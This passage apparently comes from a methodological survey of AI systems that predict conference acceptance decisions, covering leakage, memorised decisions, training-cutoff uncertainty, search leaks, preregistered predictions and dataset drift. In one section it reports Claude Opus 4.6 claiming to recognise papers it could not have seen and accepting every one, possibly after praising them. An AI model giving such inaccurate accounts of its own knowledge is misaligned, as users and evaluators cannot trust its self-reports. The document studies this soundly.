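The most suspicious result is for the AAAI conference. PaperScorer is close to 90% accurate on AAAI papers from arXiv, above the estimated noise ceiling of roughly 76% to 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are close to chance on AAAI papers. Konan and colleagues point out that accepted and rejected AAAI papers are equally long, so length can't explain the gap. They say PaperScorer ranks papers more cleanly at AAAI than anywhere else because it was trained on papers from the same collection.

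Leakage seems at least as likely. If accepted AAAI papers were so much better that a model could recognize nine in ten of them, strong general models should detect some of the difference. A quirk of the collection would produce the observed pattern, because only a model trained on the collection could learn it. Ruling out length eliminates just one such quirk. On the other hand, the ceiling comes from decisions at NeurIPS, and AAAI's could be more consistent. The ceiling also applies to real committee decisions, whereas many of these reject labels may describe something easier to predict. No published test has identified a specific leak. Because arXiv keeps dated versions of papers, researchers could repeat the test using only versions posted before AAAI announced its decisions.

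### What simple counts achieve

Konan and colleagues' logistic regression reached 61.1% accuracy on ICLR papers without understanding them. They fitted it to about 60 features, including how often certain topics come up. A second version, fitted to the arXiv collection, was 62.5% accurate there.

The table shows some of the weights. Positive numbers favor acceptance, and the features are on a common scale, so the weights are comparable.

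| Feature | ICLR | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the paper | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Sentences in the abstract | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| References to figures, per page | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| Mathematical notation | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| Share of years mentioned that are 2024 or later | +0.09 | −0.15 |
| Average sentence length | −0.18 | −0.24 |

A weight of 0.47 means that the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of *e*^0.47, or 1.6, when a paper's length (on a logarithmic scale) is one standard deviation above average. For an otherwise average paper, this raises the predicted chance of acceptance from 50% to about 62%.

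Length may predict acceptance because longer papers may contain more experiments, which reviewers like. It may also be a leak, because authors add text during the rebuttal. The regression can't separate these two explanations.

The weights can also reveal problems in a dataset. Mentions of recent years count slightly in a paper's favor at ICLR but against it on arXiv. Konan and colleagues did not balance the arXiv papers by year, and recent papers have had less time to appear in proceedings. Some papers may therefore have a reject label only because they are new, and a model could learn to reject papers that cite recent work.

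Every test should include a baseline like this, because chance is too low a standard. On ICLR papers, PaperScorer scored 18 points above chance but only 7 above simple counts. Claude Code did no better than the counts, and the smaller version of DeepReview did slightly worse. PaperScorer may rely partly on the same features. When Konan and colleagues added paper statistics to its input, the text version improved by less than a point and the page-image version got slightly worse, which suggests the models had already picked up most of this information from the papers.

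A baseline can only detect what its features measure. This one would have missed the 2024 layout leak, for example, because it uses extracted text and has no information about where the introduction starts.

### Checks that detect leakage

No single check catches every leak, but researchers can combine several:

- Record which version of each paper the test uses, with its date, and use the same stage for accepted and rejected papers.
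- Count names, acknowledgments, links and leftover source code separately for accepted and rejected papers. For page images, compare measurements such as page count and the height at which the introduction begins.
- Run a baseline on simple counts, and another on the suspicious marks alone. If the marks alone predict decisions well, the files need more cleaning.
- Train and test the system with a suspected mark left in, then with the mark removed. Huang's header experiment is an example.
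- Scramble the papers. Konan and colleagues reversed the order of pages or sections, retrained their models and lost only 1.2 to 1.3 points of accuracy, so PaperScorer doesn't depend on what comes first in a file. This check would miss a clue that survives reordering, such as colored text.
- Test the system on files from another source. PaperScorer's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 60.7% when the version trained on arXiv papers judged ICLR papers, about the same as simple counts. Real differences between conferences can also cause such a drop, so this check can raise a suspicion but can't confirm it.
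- Look at each conference and year separately, and investigate any accuracy above the noise ceiling. An average over many conferences would have hidden the AAAI result.
- Download the papers and publish the predictions before the conference decides. Camera-ready files don't exist at that point, so they can't leak anything. To rule out the influence of reviews as well, researchers have to download the papers before the rebuttal begins.

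## Can a model remember the decision?

Language models are trained on large parts of the web, where ICLR's decisions appear alongside the papers and reviews. A model could therefore "predict" an old decision by recalling it, even if the files it is given don't reveal the outcome.

A model may have stored four kinds of information about a paper during training. The first is the paper's text, which helps little because the test supplies it anyway. The second is who wrote the paper and how famous it is, which means the paper is no longer anonymous. The third is the decision, and a model that has stored it can predict correctly without judging the paper. The fourth is the paper's later influence. A model trained in 2026 may have been trained on many papers that build on an idea from 2019, so it may rate the idea as sounder than the reviewers did. Deleting the title and authors from the file doesn't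 remove that information from the model.

### Why a knowledge cutoff is weak evidence

Researchers often guard against models remembering decisions by choosing ones whose knowledge cutoff falls before the test. For example, the three models in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* have cutoffs before the ICLR 2026 submission period, and web search was off.

Stated training cutoffs can be inexact. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, January 2025 for "reliable" knowledge and July 2025 for training data. A researcher who used the earlier date would have treated six months of training data as unseen. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reported three cutoff dates for gpt-oss-120b, the model inside ReviewerToo. OpenAI declared July 2024, the model's answers to questions about past events indicated September 2023, and the model gave September 2021 when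 asked.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call a model's stated training cutoff a guideline rather than a guarantee. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and training on user feedback collected later can add newer facts. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about a presidential meeting that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. It may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. They recommend using the model's release date as the limit, or leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff.

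A training cutoff after the decision date doesn't prove that a model remembers the decision either. ICLR's deadline for 2026 papers was September 24, 2025, and its decision date was January 22, 2026. Guo later gave several models the titles of 60 of these papers and asked whether they had seen them before. The cutoffs below come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on new biomedical studies.

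| Model | Stated cutoff | Titles recognized, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 28 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both have training cutoffs after the decisions, but only Opus recognized the papers. Astra may have less information about them, or it may be less likely to answer yes.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. Models do better on forecasting questions from before their cutoff, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that this instruction closed only 48% of the gap across nine models. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitical ones, which get more press coverage. Famous papers may be similarly hard for a model to ignore.

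A training cutoff is more convincing when researchers also test the model's memory. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o review 276 papers from finance conferences held in 2024. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 1, 2023, four weeks before the earliest publication among the papers. Papers that it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years, although only 18 papers did so. Given the titles and authors, GPT-4o answered that it didn't know the publication status of 90% of the papers. It claimed that a paper was published more often for unpublished papers than for published ones.

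The three researchers repeated the study with GPT-5, whose cutoff is a year later. GPT-5 named the right journal for four papers, and the researchers dropped the two that had been submitted or online before the cutoff. With this design, the models are unlikely to have recalled the outcomes, but they may still have known a draft's reputation, and the files showed the authors' names.

### How web search lets the answer back in

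An AI reviewer with web access can look up the decision instead of remembering it. Searching for an ICLR paper's title can lead to its OpenReview page, where the decision is public. The author's website may also list the decision.

Limiting a search to pages dated before the decision does not reliably keep the decision out of the results. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article. Missing information can also reveal a decision, since any submission absent from a conference's complete list of accepted papers was not accepted.

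On 93 yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 without search, about the same as answering 50% every time. Pages free of later information didn't improve the score, but pages that gave strong hints or the answer itself improved it to 0.11.

Researchers can block the most obvious sites. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of papers from the Nature journals, excluded four publisher and preprint domains so that its AI reviewers could not find the published papers or their reviews. The outcome may still appear on other sites, such as university news pages.

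Filtering the search results helps too, but some leaks get through. In *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter (1.37%) contained later facts. If such results are spread evenly, a system that reads 50 results has about an even chance of seeing at least one. For a test on decided papers, it is safer to switch search off or give the system a fixed collection of older documents.

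### What GPT-5.5 claimed to remember

Konan and colleagues chose GPT-5.5 for their memory test because its December 2025 cutoff falls after ICLR's 2025 decisions but before its 2026 decisions. They drew 200 papers, half of them accepted, from each of their two collections. GPT-5.5 had already predicted these decisions in the main test. They used five different prompts to ask whether it remembered each paper's decision. The table gives the ICLR results.

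| What the model received | 2025: claimed to remember | 2025: right when it claimed | 2026: claimed to remember | 2026: right when it claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 30% | 79% | 7% | 50% |
| Title and abstract | 22% | 65% | 4% | 75% |
| Title and abstract, multiple choice | 33% | 65% | 0% | – |
| First sentence after the abstract | 52% | 54% | 25% | 48% |
| Prompt worded as if it could look up the outcome | 44% | 51% | 25% | 48% |

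The model answered that it remembered far more papers from 2025 than from 2026, as its cutoff would suggest. But under two of the prompts, it also answered that it knew the decisions on a quarter of the 2026 papers, though none of those decisions had been made before its cutoff. Those answers must have been guesses, and about half were right. Some of its answers about 2025 papers were probably guesses too.

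The 79% for titles covers only about 28 papers, so it is weak evidence of memory. GPT-5.5 also answered "accept" for 65% of the ICLR papers it claimed to remember. Its balanced accuracy across all its claimed ICLR decisions was 44%, no better than chance. It therefore seems to have recognized mostly accepted papers and guessed "accept".

If GPT-5.5 were using remembered decisions, it should have been more accurate on the papers it recognized. Konan and colleagues counted a paper as recognized if the model claimed to remember it under any of the five prompts.

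| Papers | Accuracy on recognized papers | Accuracy on other papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 57% of 74 | 70% of 18 |
| ICLR 2026 | 62% of 47 | 64% of 60 |
| All ICLR | 58% of 121 | 65% of 78 |
| All arXiv | 67% of 142 | 66% of 57 |

In both collections, the model was no more accurate on papers it recognized than on the others, but the samples are small. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −21 to +7 points for ICLR and from −13 to +16 for arXiv, so memory could still help considerably on the arXiv papers. Recognition is also loosely defined, and false claims of recognition could hide a few papers that the model did remember. However, accuracy didn't rise with the number of prompts under which the model recognized a paper.

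Konan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to write each paper's abstract from its title. The average overlap with the real abstracts was at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even unrelated abstracts usually share enough common words to score much higher, so the model probably declined to write anything in most cases. If so, the result doesn't show whether it had stored the abstracts.

In a smaller sample of 50 ICLR papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a January 2025 cutoff, claimed to remember at most 4% under any prompt.

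### What Claude recognized

Guo's title test asked each model whether it recognized a paper, and had it guess the first author, the venue and whether the paper had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 28 papers and named an author for 27 of them, all correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 24 and named every first author correctly. Neither reported recognizing any of 20 titles that Guo had invented, so these two models do remember papers. GPT-6.1 Sol recognized none of the 60 titles, and two Gemini 4 models recognized one and three.

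Claude Opus 4.6 behaved differently. Guo had it review decided ICLR 2026 papers and state at the end of each review whether it recognized the paper. It claimed to recognize 11 of 39 papers and accepted all 11, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that had been withdrawn. To estimate how many of these it would normally accept, Guo used its acceptance rate on papers with the same outcome that it didn't claim to recognize.

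| Outcome at ICLR | Accepted, claimed to recognize | Accepted, no claim | Expected among claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3.0 |
| Poster | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 1.2 |
| Rejected, average rating 5 or more | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Rejected, average rating 3 or less | none | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 11 of 11 | 8 of 28 | 5.1 |

Even allowing for the small numbers behind the expected count, Guo puts the probability of 11 acceptances at 0.0006.

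Opus 4.6 can't have remembered these decisions, because its training data end months before ICLR made them. It didn't recognize any of the 39 papers in the title test either. But it claimed to recognize 19 ICLR 2027 submissions that first appeared on arXiv three to nine months after its release. Guo's prompt asked for the rating first and for recognition last, so the model may have called a paper familiar because it had just praised it.

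The association was weaker on the 2027 submissions. Opus 4.6 accepted 15 of the 19 it claimed to recognize (79%), compared with 62% of a random sample, a difference that chance could explain.

Opus 5.5 does remember ICLR 2026 papers, but this did not make it more likely to accept them. It claimed to recognize 14 papers in its reviews and accepted 5 of them, exactly the number expected.

### How recognition can bias a verdict

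Konan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 about decisions and found its claims unreliable. Guo's clearest result is that newer Claude models can identify who wrote a paper. These results are compatible, because a model can identify the author without remembering the decision. But we can't assume that the reassuring result for GPT-5.5 applies to Claude models, which remember more papers.

Recognizing a paper can help a model even if it doesn't know the decision, because accepted papers get more attention. Opus 5.5 recognized 10 of 15 orals, 8 of 15 posters, 6 of 15 rejected papers and 4 of 15 withdrawn ones. A program that accepted exactly the recognized papers, without judging the research, would be right on 18 of the 30 accepted papers and 20 of the 30 others, for a balanced accuracy of 63%, give or take 12 points. Orals are much rarer at the real conference, so the same rule would reach about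 57% to 59% there, which is still above chance.

Author identity could also bias a model toward famous researchers, as it can bias human reviewers. Lu, Luo and Yu describe an experiment in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when the only author name they saw was an unknown researcher's, compared with 23% when it was a Nobel laureate's.

There is little evidence so far that Opus 5.5 used its memories this way. Guo's data include 18 decided papers that Opus 5.5 recognized in memory tests but Opus 4.6 did not. On these papers, Opus 5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 69% and Opus 4.6 had 66%, but with so few papers, only a very large advantage would have been visible.

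### Comparing papers from before and after the cutoff

If a model relies on memory, its accuracy should fall on papers decided after its training cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, treats such a drop as a warning that earlier scores partly reflect stored knowledge. The AI Scientist's accuracy was also lower on ICLR 2025 papers (66%) than on older ones (69%), but chance could explain that gap.

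Accuracy can also drop because the newer papers are different. PaperScorer's accuracy fell from 70.9% on ICLR 2025 papers to 66.5% on ICLR 2026 papers, although Konan and colleagues chose a base model that they believe predates both sets of decisions. They point to the disrupted 2026 cycle, in which the average ratings of accepted and rejected papers were unusually close together.

Changes in papers over time can also hide the effects of memory. Guo found that models give higher ratings to ICLR 2027 submissions that first appeared on arXiv in July 2026 or later. At the same human rating, GPT-6 Astra placed these papers about 5 percentiles higher than earlier ones. No decisions existed yet, so the model couldn't have recalled them. If familiarity had raised its scores for older papers by a similar amount, the two effects would have canceled out.

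A better method is to test two models with different cutoffs on the same years:

memory gain ≈ (older papers − newer papers, later-cutoff model) − (older papers − newer papers, earlier-cutoff model)

Any change in the papers that affects both models equally then cancels out. GPT-5.5 could have seen the 2025 decisions but not the 2026 ones, and its accuracy was 61% for 2025 and 65% for 2026. PaperScorer, the model with the earlier cutoff, had accuracies of 70.9% and 66.5%. The memory gain is therefore (61 − 65) − (70.9 − 66.5), or about −8 points, whereas memory should have made it positive. This is only a rough check because the two systems differ in much more than their cutoffs. Konan and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a text model based on Qwen3, whose cutoff falls after the 2025 decisions. Its accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% for the model based on the older Qwen2.5.

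When a test uses citations instead of decisions, a model may also do worse on newer papers because they have had less time to collect citations. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a model to predict the citations of papers that a conference had rejected but another venue later published. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with citations on a random sample of these papers, but 0.65 on papers that became public after the base model's cutoff. The drop could mean that the model remembered some of the older papers, but it is hard to interpret because the correlation over the whole set was 0.61, lower than in either group. Rasool and colleagues say that these comparisons don't measure contamination from the base model's training.

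### Predictions registered before the decisions

The strongest remedy is to record predictions before the outcome exists. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for forecasting, though it means waiting for the results. Guo is doing it for ICLR 2027 with four plans, all written between November 11 and 16, 2026:

- Plan 1 covers 143 submissions, reviewed by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and, for most of them, Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon reviewed 39.
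- Plan 2 adds 1,000 randomly drawn submissions, reviewed by the two GPT models.
- Plan 3 compares an older and a newer version of Claude Opus on 200 of those submissions, and two Gemini models on 60.
- Plan 4 reuses existing reviews to test whether setting a separate cutoff score for each model version changes balanced accuracy.

Guo timestamped each plan on the Bitcoin blockchain, so anyone can check that the files existed before the decisions. The first three plans contain six questions.

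| Question | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do a model's percentiles predict acceptance as well as one human's first rating? | AUC within 0.05 is comparable; a gap of 0.10 or more is better or worse | Pending |
| Do they add information to the average first human rating? | Logistic regression with a 95% interval | Pending |
| Are the model's ratings informative? | AUC of 0.70 or more is informative; 0.60 or less is not | Pending |
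| Do papers posted later get higher percentiles? | The earlier pattern recurs in the 1,000 submissions | Yes, by about 5 points |
| Do newer versions accept fewer papers? | A fall of at least 25 points | Yes, by 52 and 53 points |
| Do two versions rank papers equally well? | AUC within 0.05 | Pending |

The pending results can't be out as of December 5, 2026. Guo plans to publish them after ICLR's final decisions, which are scheduled for December 16 in the call for papers and a week earlier in the author guidelines.

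Plan 2 should give the most precise answers. If ICLR accepts 30% of papers, an AUC near 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.04 with 1,000 papers, but about 0.11 with the 119 new papers in plan 1. That is too few papers to reliably distinguish a comparable model from a worse one. The comparison with a human rating also favors the human, because area chairs see that rating when they decide.

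Registering predictions before decisions come out rules out memory of the decision, but a model's training data may still include the paper or information about its authors. Opus 5.5 recognized 2 of 30 ICLR 2027 titles. Guo used only submissions with a version on arXiv, which were 29% of those checked. A good result would therefore apply most directly to papers that were already public when the model reviewed them.

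## Do results from one year or venue hold for the next?

Even a model that has not memorized any decisions and is tested on clean files can fail on next year's papers because of dataset drift, which is any change in the papers, rules or reviewers between years or venues. A test on old papers measures how well a system reproduces the standards of those years, but authors and program chairs want predictions for the coming year.

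### What changed at ICLR from 2020 to 2026

Konan and colleagues compared ICLR's rules and ratings from year to year. The table adds acceptance rates among papers that received a decision, calculated from Wen's counts and, for 2026, ICLR's. The 2024 ratings come from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*.

| Year | Page limit at submission | Rating options | Acceptance rate | Average rating, accepted | Average rating, rejected | Gap |
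|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | Four | – | 6.25 | 3.67 | 2.58 |
| 2021 | 8 | 1 to 10 | 33% | 6.53 | 5.03 | 1.50 |
| 2022 | 9 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 42% | 6.62 | 4.67 | 1.95 |
| 2023 | 9 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 41% | 6.60 | 4.67 | 1.93 |
| 2024 | 9 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 40% | 6.44 | 4.73 | 1.71 |
| 2025 | 10 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 43% | 6.47 | 4.80 | 1.67 |
| 2026 | 9 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 39% | 5.40 | 3.96 | 1.44 |

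Page limits matter because paper length was the strongest predictor among the simple counts in Konan and colleagues' study. An eight-page paper was at the limit in 2021 but two pages under it in 2025.

The same rating can also mean different things in different years. In 2021, an 8 placed a paper in the top half of accepted papers, while from 2022 to 2025 it meant only "accept". Wen's rule of accepting every paper with an average above 5.8 matched 90.65% of decisions in 2025, but in 2026 the average accepted paper scored below 5.8. If ratings follow bell curves with the averages and spreads that Paper Copilot lists, only about 30% of the papers accepted in 2026 would score above that cutoff. With withdrawn papers counted as rejected, the rule's accuracy would be about 79%, compared with 72% for rejecting every paper. Lowering the cutoff to 4.8 would raise accuracy to about 85%. Konan and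 colleagues avoid the problem by converting each rating to a percentile within its year.

The papers also changed. Submissions grew from about 3,000 in 2021 to 19,525 in 2026. Zheng (2026) found in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* that the average abstract grew from 161 words in 2018 to 189 in 2025, and that a measure of long words outside the field's technical vocabulary rose by a third. Most of that rise came after 2023, once authors could write with ChatGPT. Konan and colleagues note that each year also brings new methods and benchmarks that change what counts as a strong paper.

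The reasons for rejection also change from year to year. Wen counted 70 desk rejections at ICLR 2025, while ICLR reported 779 for 2026, partly because the program chairs had begun searching submissions for references to papers that don't exist. A test that includes desk-rejected papers has a different mix of rejected papers in 2026 than in 2025.

### Why ICLR 2026 was unusual

According to the ICLR reviewer guide, authors and reviewers were to discuss papers from November 11 to December 3, 2025, and reviewers could change their ratings. The leak of reviewers' identities cut the discussion short. ICLR froze the review forms on November 27 and then reset the ratings.

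Authors and reviewers had about sixteen days to discuss papers at ICLR 2026, although Konan and colleagues write that discussion was not allowed. The new area chairs read the comments, but no rating changes were kept. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models the conference as accepting the papers with the highest average ratings. In that model, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating of a paper by one level would flip the decision for about 30% of submissions. The real area chairs could use the comments to make up for some of the lost changes.

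Konan and colleagues take the 2026 gap between the average ratings of accepted and rejected papers, 1.44 points and the smallest in their data, as a sign that the year was different. The gap was almost as small in 2021, an ordinary year, but ICLR used a different rating scale then. ICLR also changed the scale between 2025 and 2026, which hides some of the narrowing. A marginal reject and a marginal accept were one point apart in 2025 (5 and 6) but two points apart in 2026 (4 and 6), which should have widened the gap.

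The gap in average rating between accepted and rejected papers is easier to compare across years when divided by the typical spread of ratings within each group. Paper Copilot's figures give 2.06 for 2024, 2.05 for 2025 and 1.70 for 2026. If ratings follow bell curves, a random accepted paper had a higher average rating than a random rejected one about 93% of the time in 2025 and 89% in 2026.

This seems to conflict with ICLR's retrospective, in which the program chairs report that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. But the 2025 ratings are from after the reviewers' discussion, while the 2026 ratings are from before it. A fair check would use first-round ratings for both years. The retrospective gives no figures, but researchers could make the comparison using the archive of first-round 2025 ratings that Arbuzov and colleagues used.

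### Training on past years and testing on later ones

Konan and colleagues trained one version of PaperScorer on papers from 2020 to 2025 and another on the same years plus 2026. Both versions leave out 2024 because of its camera-ready files. The table shows their accuracy on papers held out of training.

| Input | Training papers | Tested on 2025 | Tested on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page images | Through 2025 | 68.1% | 62.6% |
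| Page images | Through 2026 | 70.9% | 66.5% |
| Text | Through 2025 | 68.3% | 63.5% |
| Text | Through 2026 | 69.4% | 63.7% |

To predict 2026 decisions before making any, a conference could have used only models trained on data through 2025. The page-image model trained this way was 62.6% accurate on 2026 papers, 5.5 points lower than on 2025 papers. With roughly 680 test papers from 2025 and 990 from 2026, the 95% interval for the drop is about 1 to 10 points. The logistic regression on simple counts reached 61.1% on ICLR papers, so most of PaperScorer's advantage over it may disappear in a new year.

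PaperScorer's headline accuracy of 68.3% doesn't reflect this loss, because Konan and colleagues split each year's papers at random, with 85% for training and 10% for testing. For every 2026 paper in the test, the model had trained on eight or nine others from 2026 and their decisions, from which it could learn that year's topics, page limits and standards. A random split therefore measures how well a model predicts other decisions from a year it has trained on.

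*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models cope with changing data, recommends a table with one row for each training period and one column for each test period:

*M*ᵢⱼ = performance on period *j* of a model trained on all data through period *i*

When *i* and *j* are equal, the cell holds the usual held-out score. When *j* is later than *i*, it holds a score on a future year. For page images, the usual scores are 68.1% for 2025 and 66.5% for 2026, and the only future score (*i* = 2025, *j* = 2026) is 62.6%.

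Konan and colleagues conclude that a model in regular use needs retraining as new decisions come out, but their figures only partly support this. Adding 2026 papers to the training collection raised the page-image model's accuracy by 3.9 points on 2026 papers and 2.8 points on 2025 papers, so only 1.1 points of the gain are specific to 2026. The rest may come from the collection being about two thirds larger, since larger collections also helped in their other experiments. For text, accuracy on 2026 papers rose by just 0.2 points, less than on 2025 papers.

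Even with 2026 papers in training, both versions scored 4 to 6 points lower on 2026 papers than on 2025 papers. Much of the drop seems to come from 2026 decisions being harder to predict rather than from outdated training. Konan and colleagues also found that DeepReview and general models were less accurate on 2026 papers, though GPT-5.5 with page images was an exception.

Outdated training data is still a plausible cause of some of the loss. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measured this effect by taking a model's error on a test year and subtracting the error of a model trained on that same year, which removes the difficulty of the year. In all three text collections, the remaining error grew with the number of years between training and test, and it was larger when the training data were older than the test data than when they were newer. To apply this method to ICLR, researchers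 would have to keep the training sets the same size by replacing older papers with 2026 papers instead of adding them. They would also need to test on more than one future year, because the only one tested so far was the year of the disruption.

### From ICLR to arXiv and back

Konan and colleagues tested each page-image model on the other collection as well.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accept recall | Reject recall | Accuracy | AUC |
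|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | ICLR | 69% | 67% | 68.3% | 0.736 |
| arXiv | ICLR | 52% | 69% | 60.7% | 0.653 |
| arXiv | arXiv | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 0.843 |
| ICLR | arXiv | 50% | 78% | 64.2% | 0.719 |

On the unfamiliar collection, both models still correctly classified most rejected papers but only about half of the accepted ones. They seem to predict rejection for papers that differ from their training data.

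Konan and colleagues tried to correct a model that rejected too often by lowering its threshold, which they chose using a small sample of labeled papers from the other collection. Accept recall rose above 88%, but reject recall fell below 40%. Their average stayed at about 64%, the same as when they were 50% and 78%, so accuracy didn't improve. Even the threshold that worked best on the test papers hardly helped.

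Changing the threshold cannot fix a poor ranking, because it only moves the cutoff in a list of papers sorted by score. If accepted and rejected papers are mixed together in that list, lowering the cutoff accepts more of both. AUC measures the ranking itself, as the share of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper scores higher. On ICLR papers, that share was 74% for the model trained on ICLR and 65% for the model trained on arXiv.

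The text version behaved differently when trained on ICLR and tested on arXiv, correctly identifying only 28% of accepted papers but 91% of rejected ones. Its accuracy was 59.5%, yet its AUC was 0.723, as good as on ICLR papers (0.721). A lower threshold for predicting acceptance would probably have raised its accuracy, but Konan and colleagues report the threshold experiment only for page images.

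Differences between venues may explain more of the loss in accuracy than differences between files. The ICLR model was 73.9% accurate on the ICLR papers in the arXiv collection, although there were only 105, and it was less accurate on papers from other conferences. The system with the best average across venues may also not be the best for a particular one. The arXiv-trained PaperScorer led overall, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate on papers from ICCV, a computer-vision conference.

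### Reviewers' preferences changed

If ratings become less closely tied to some feature of the papers, either the reviewers or the papers may have changed. Zheng separated the two with a "frozen rater", a set of 81,850 AI reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. One family of models had written them all between February and April 2025, using one prompt, so the standard was the same for every year. Zheng compared them with 124,615 human reviews:

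change in human preference = change in human weight − change in AI weight

A feature's weight measures how strongly it is associated with higher ratings. For long non-technical words in the abstract, the human weight was 0.142 in 2018. This means that an abstract one standard deviation above average on this measure was associated with a rating 0.142 standard deviations higher, other measured features being equal. By 2025 the human weight had fallen by about 0.16, to −0.015, while the AI weight had barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random word lists, and none showed a comparable decline.

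The method assumes that changes in the papers affect human and AI weights in the same direction. The cause is also uncertain. Zheng suggests that reviewers gave less credit for elaborate wording once AI made it easy to produce, but the human weight had already dipped to 0.018 in 2020, before ChatGPT. The practical effect is small, because the measured features together explained only about 2% of the variation in human ratings in 2018 and 0.2% in 2025.

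Still, the study shows how an AI reviewer can become outdated without anyone noticing. The frozen rater's scores correlated at 0.245 with human scores, which is ordinary for two human reviewers. Yet in recent years it gave higher scores for long words, which people no longer did, and no credit for the varied sentence lengths that people scored higher. A system trained to imitate old reviews could keep old preferences in the same way.

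Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the reasoning in 2,683 ICLR reviews from 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025. The share of reviews that relied mainly on impressions rose from 11% to 35%, and the share with explicit, evidence-based analysis fell from 23% to 16%. But the 2025 reviews were all of accepted papers, while the earlier ones were of randomly chosen papers, so the samples aren't fully comparable. Between 2022 and 2023, when the sampling was the same, the average reasoning score also fell, from 3.03 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

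Claude judged the reviews without seeing the papers, so it couldn't check whether the criticisms were right. Its labels also matched an older Claude model's on only 33% of 85 reviews. Chen and colleagues call the trend descriptive and list possible causes, including the conference's growth, new reviewing policies and AI-assisted writing.

### When AI writes some of the reviews

Some of the decisions that AI reviewers try to predict now depend partly on other AI reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Emi also ran the detector, which Pangram sells, on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labeled none fully AI-generated. That suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many AI reviews the detector missed. Authors used AI too,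 and the detector flagged more than half of the text in 9% of submissions.

Baumann and colleagues found that about two in five of the papers under review had both a human review and a fully AI-generated one. It is unclear how much the AI reviews influenced decisions. ICLR ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews were flagged by both detectors, so some area chairs may have given those reviews less weight.

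AI-written reviews among a paper's official reviews could make AI reviewers look better at predicting decisions, because models tend to agree with each other. In a test on 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49, while AI and human scores had an average correlation of 0.15. Across the conference, the scores of two human reviewers had a correlation of 0.18. The table shows how well a new reviewer's score would match the average of a paper's four official ratings, calculated from these figures on the assumption that all reviewers' scores vary equally.

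| Official reviews | New AI reviewer | New human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Four human | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Three human, one AI | 0.38 | 0.28 |

If an AI review replaced one of the human reviews, the AI reviewer would go from behind the human to well ahead, even though neither had become better at judging papers. The 0.49 comes from a small sample, and AI reviews submitted by real reviewers may be more varied. But the calculation shows that an AI reviewer can agree more closely with recent decisions partly because it is similar to the AI models that helped produce them. Researchers could check for this by reporting results separately for papers with and without detected AI reviews.

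### How to split and report a test

To estimate performance at the next conference, researchers should use only earlier years to train the system and choose settings, prompts and thresholds, then test on the following year. For ICLR, that could mean training through 2021 and testing on 2022, then training through 2022 and testing on 2023, and so on. Repeating the test would show whether the loss in 2026 was normal. To support a claim about new venues, they should leave one conference out of training entirely and test on it.

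Results for each year and venue should appear separately, with the number of papers, the acceptance rate, both recalls and AUC. The recalls show whether a system has started to reject too many papers, and AUC shows whether its ranking has worsened. A baseline of simple counts, trained on the same earlier years, would help show whether a fall in accuracy is specific to the system.

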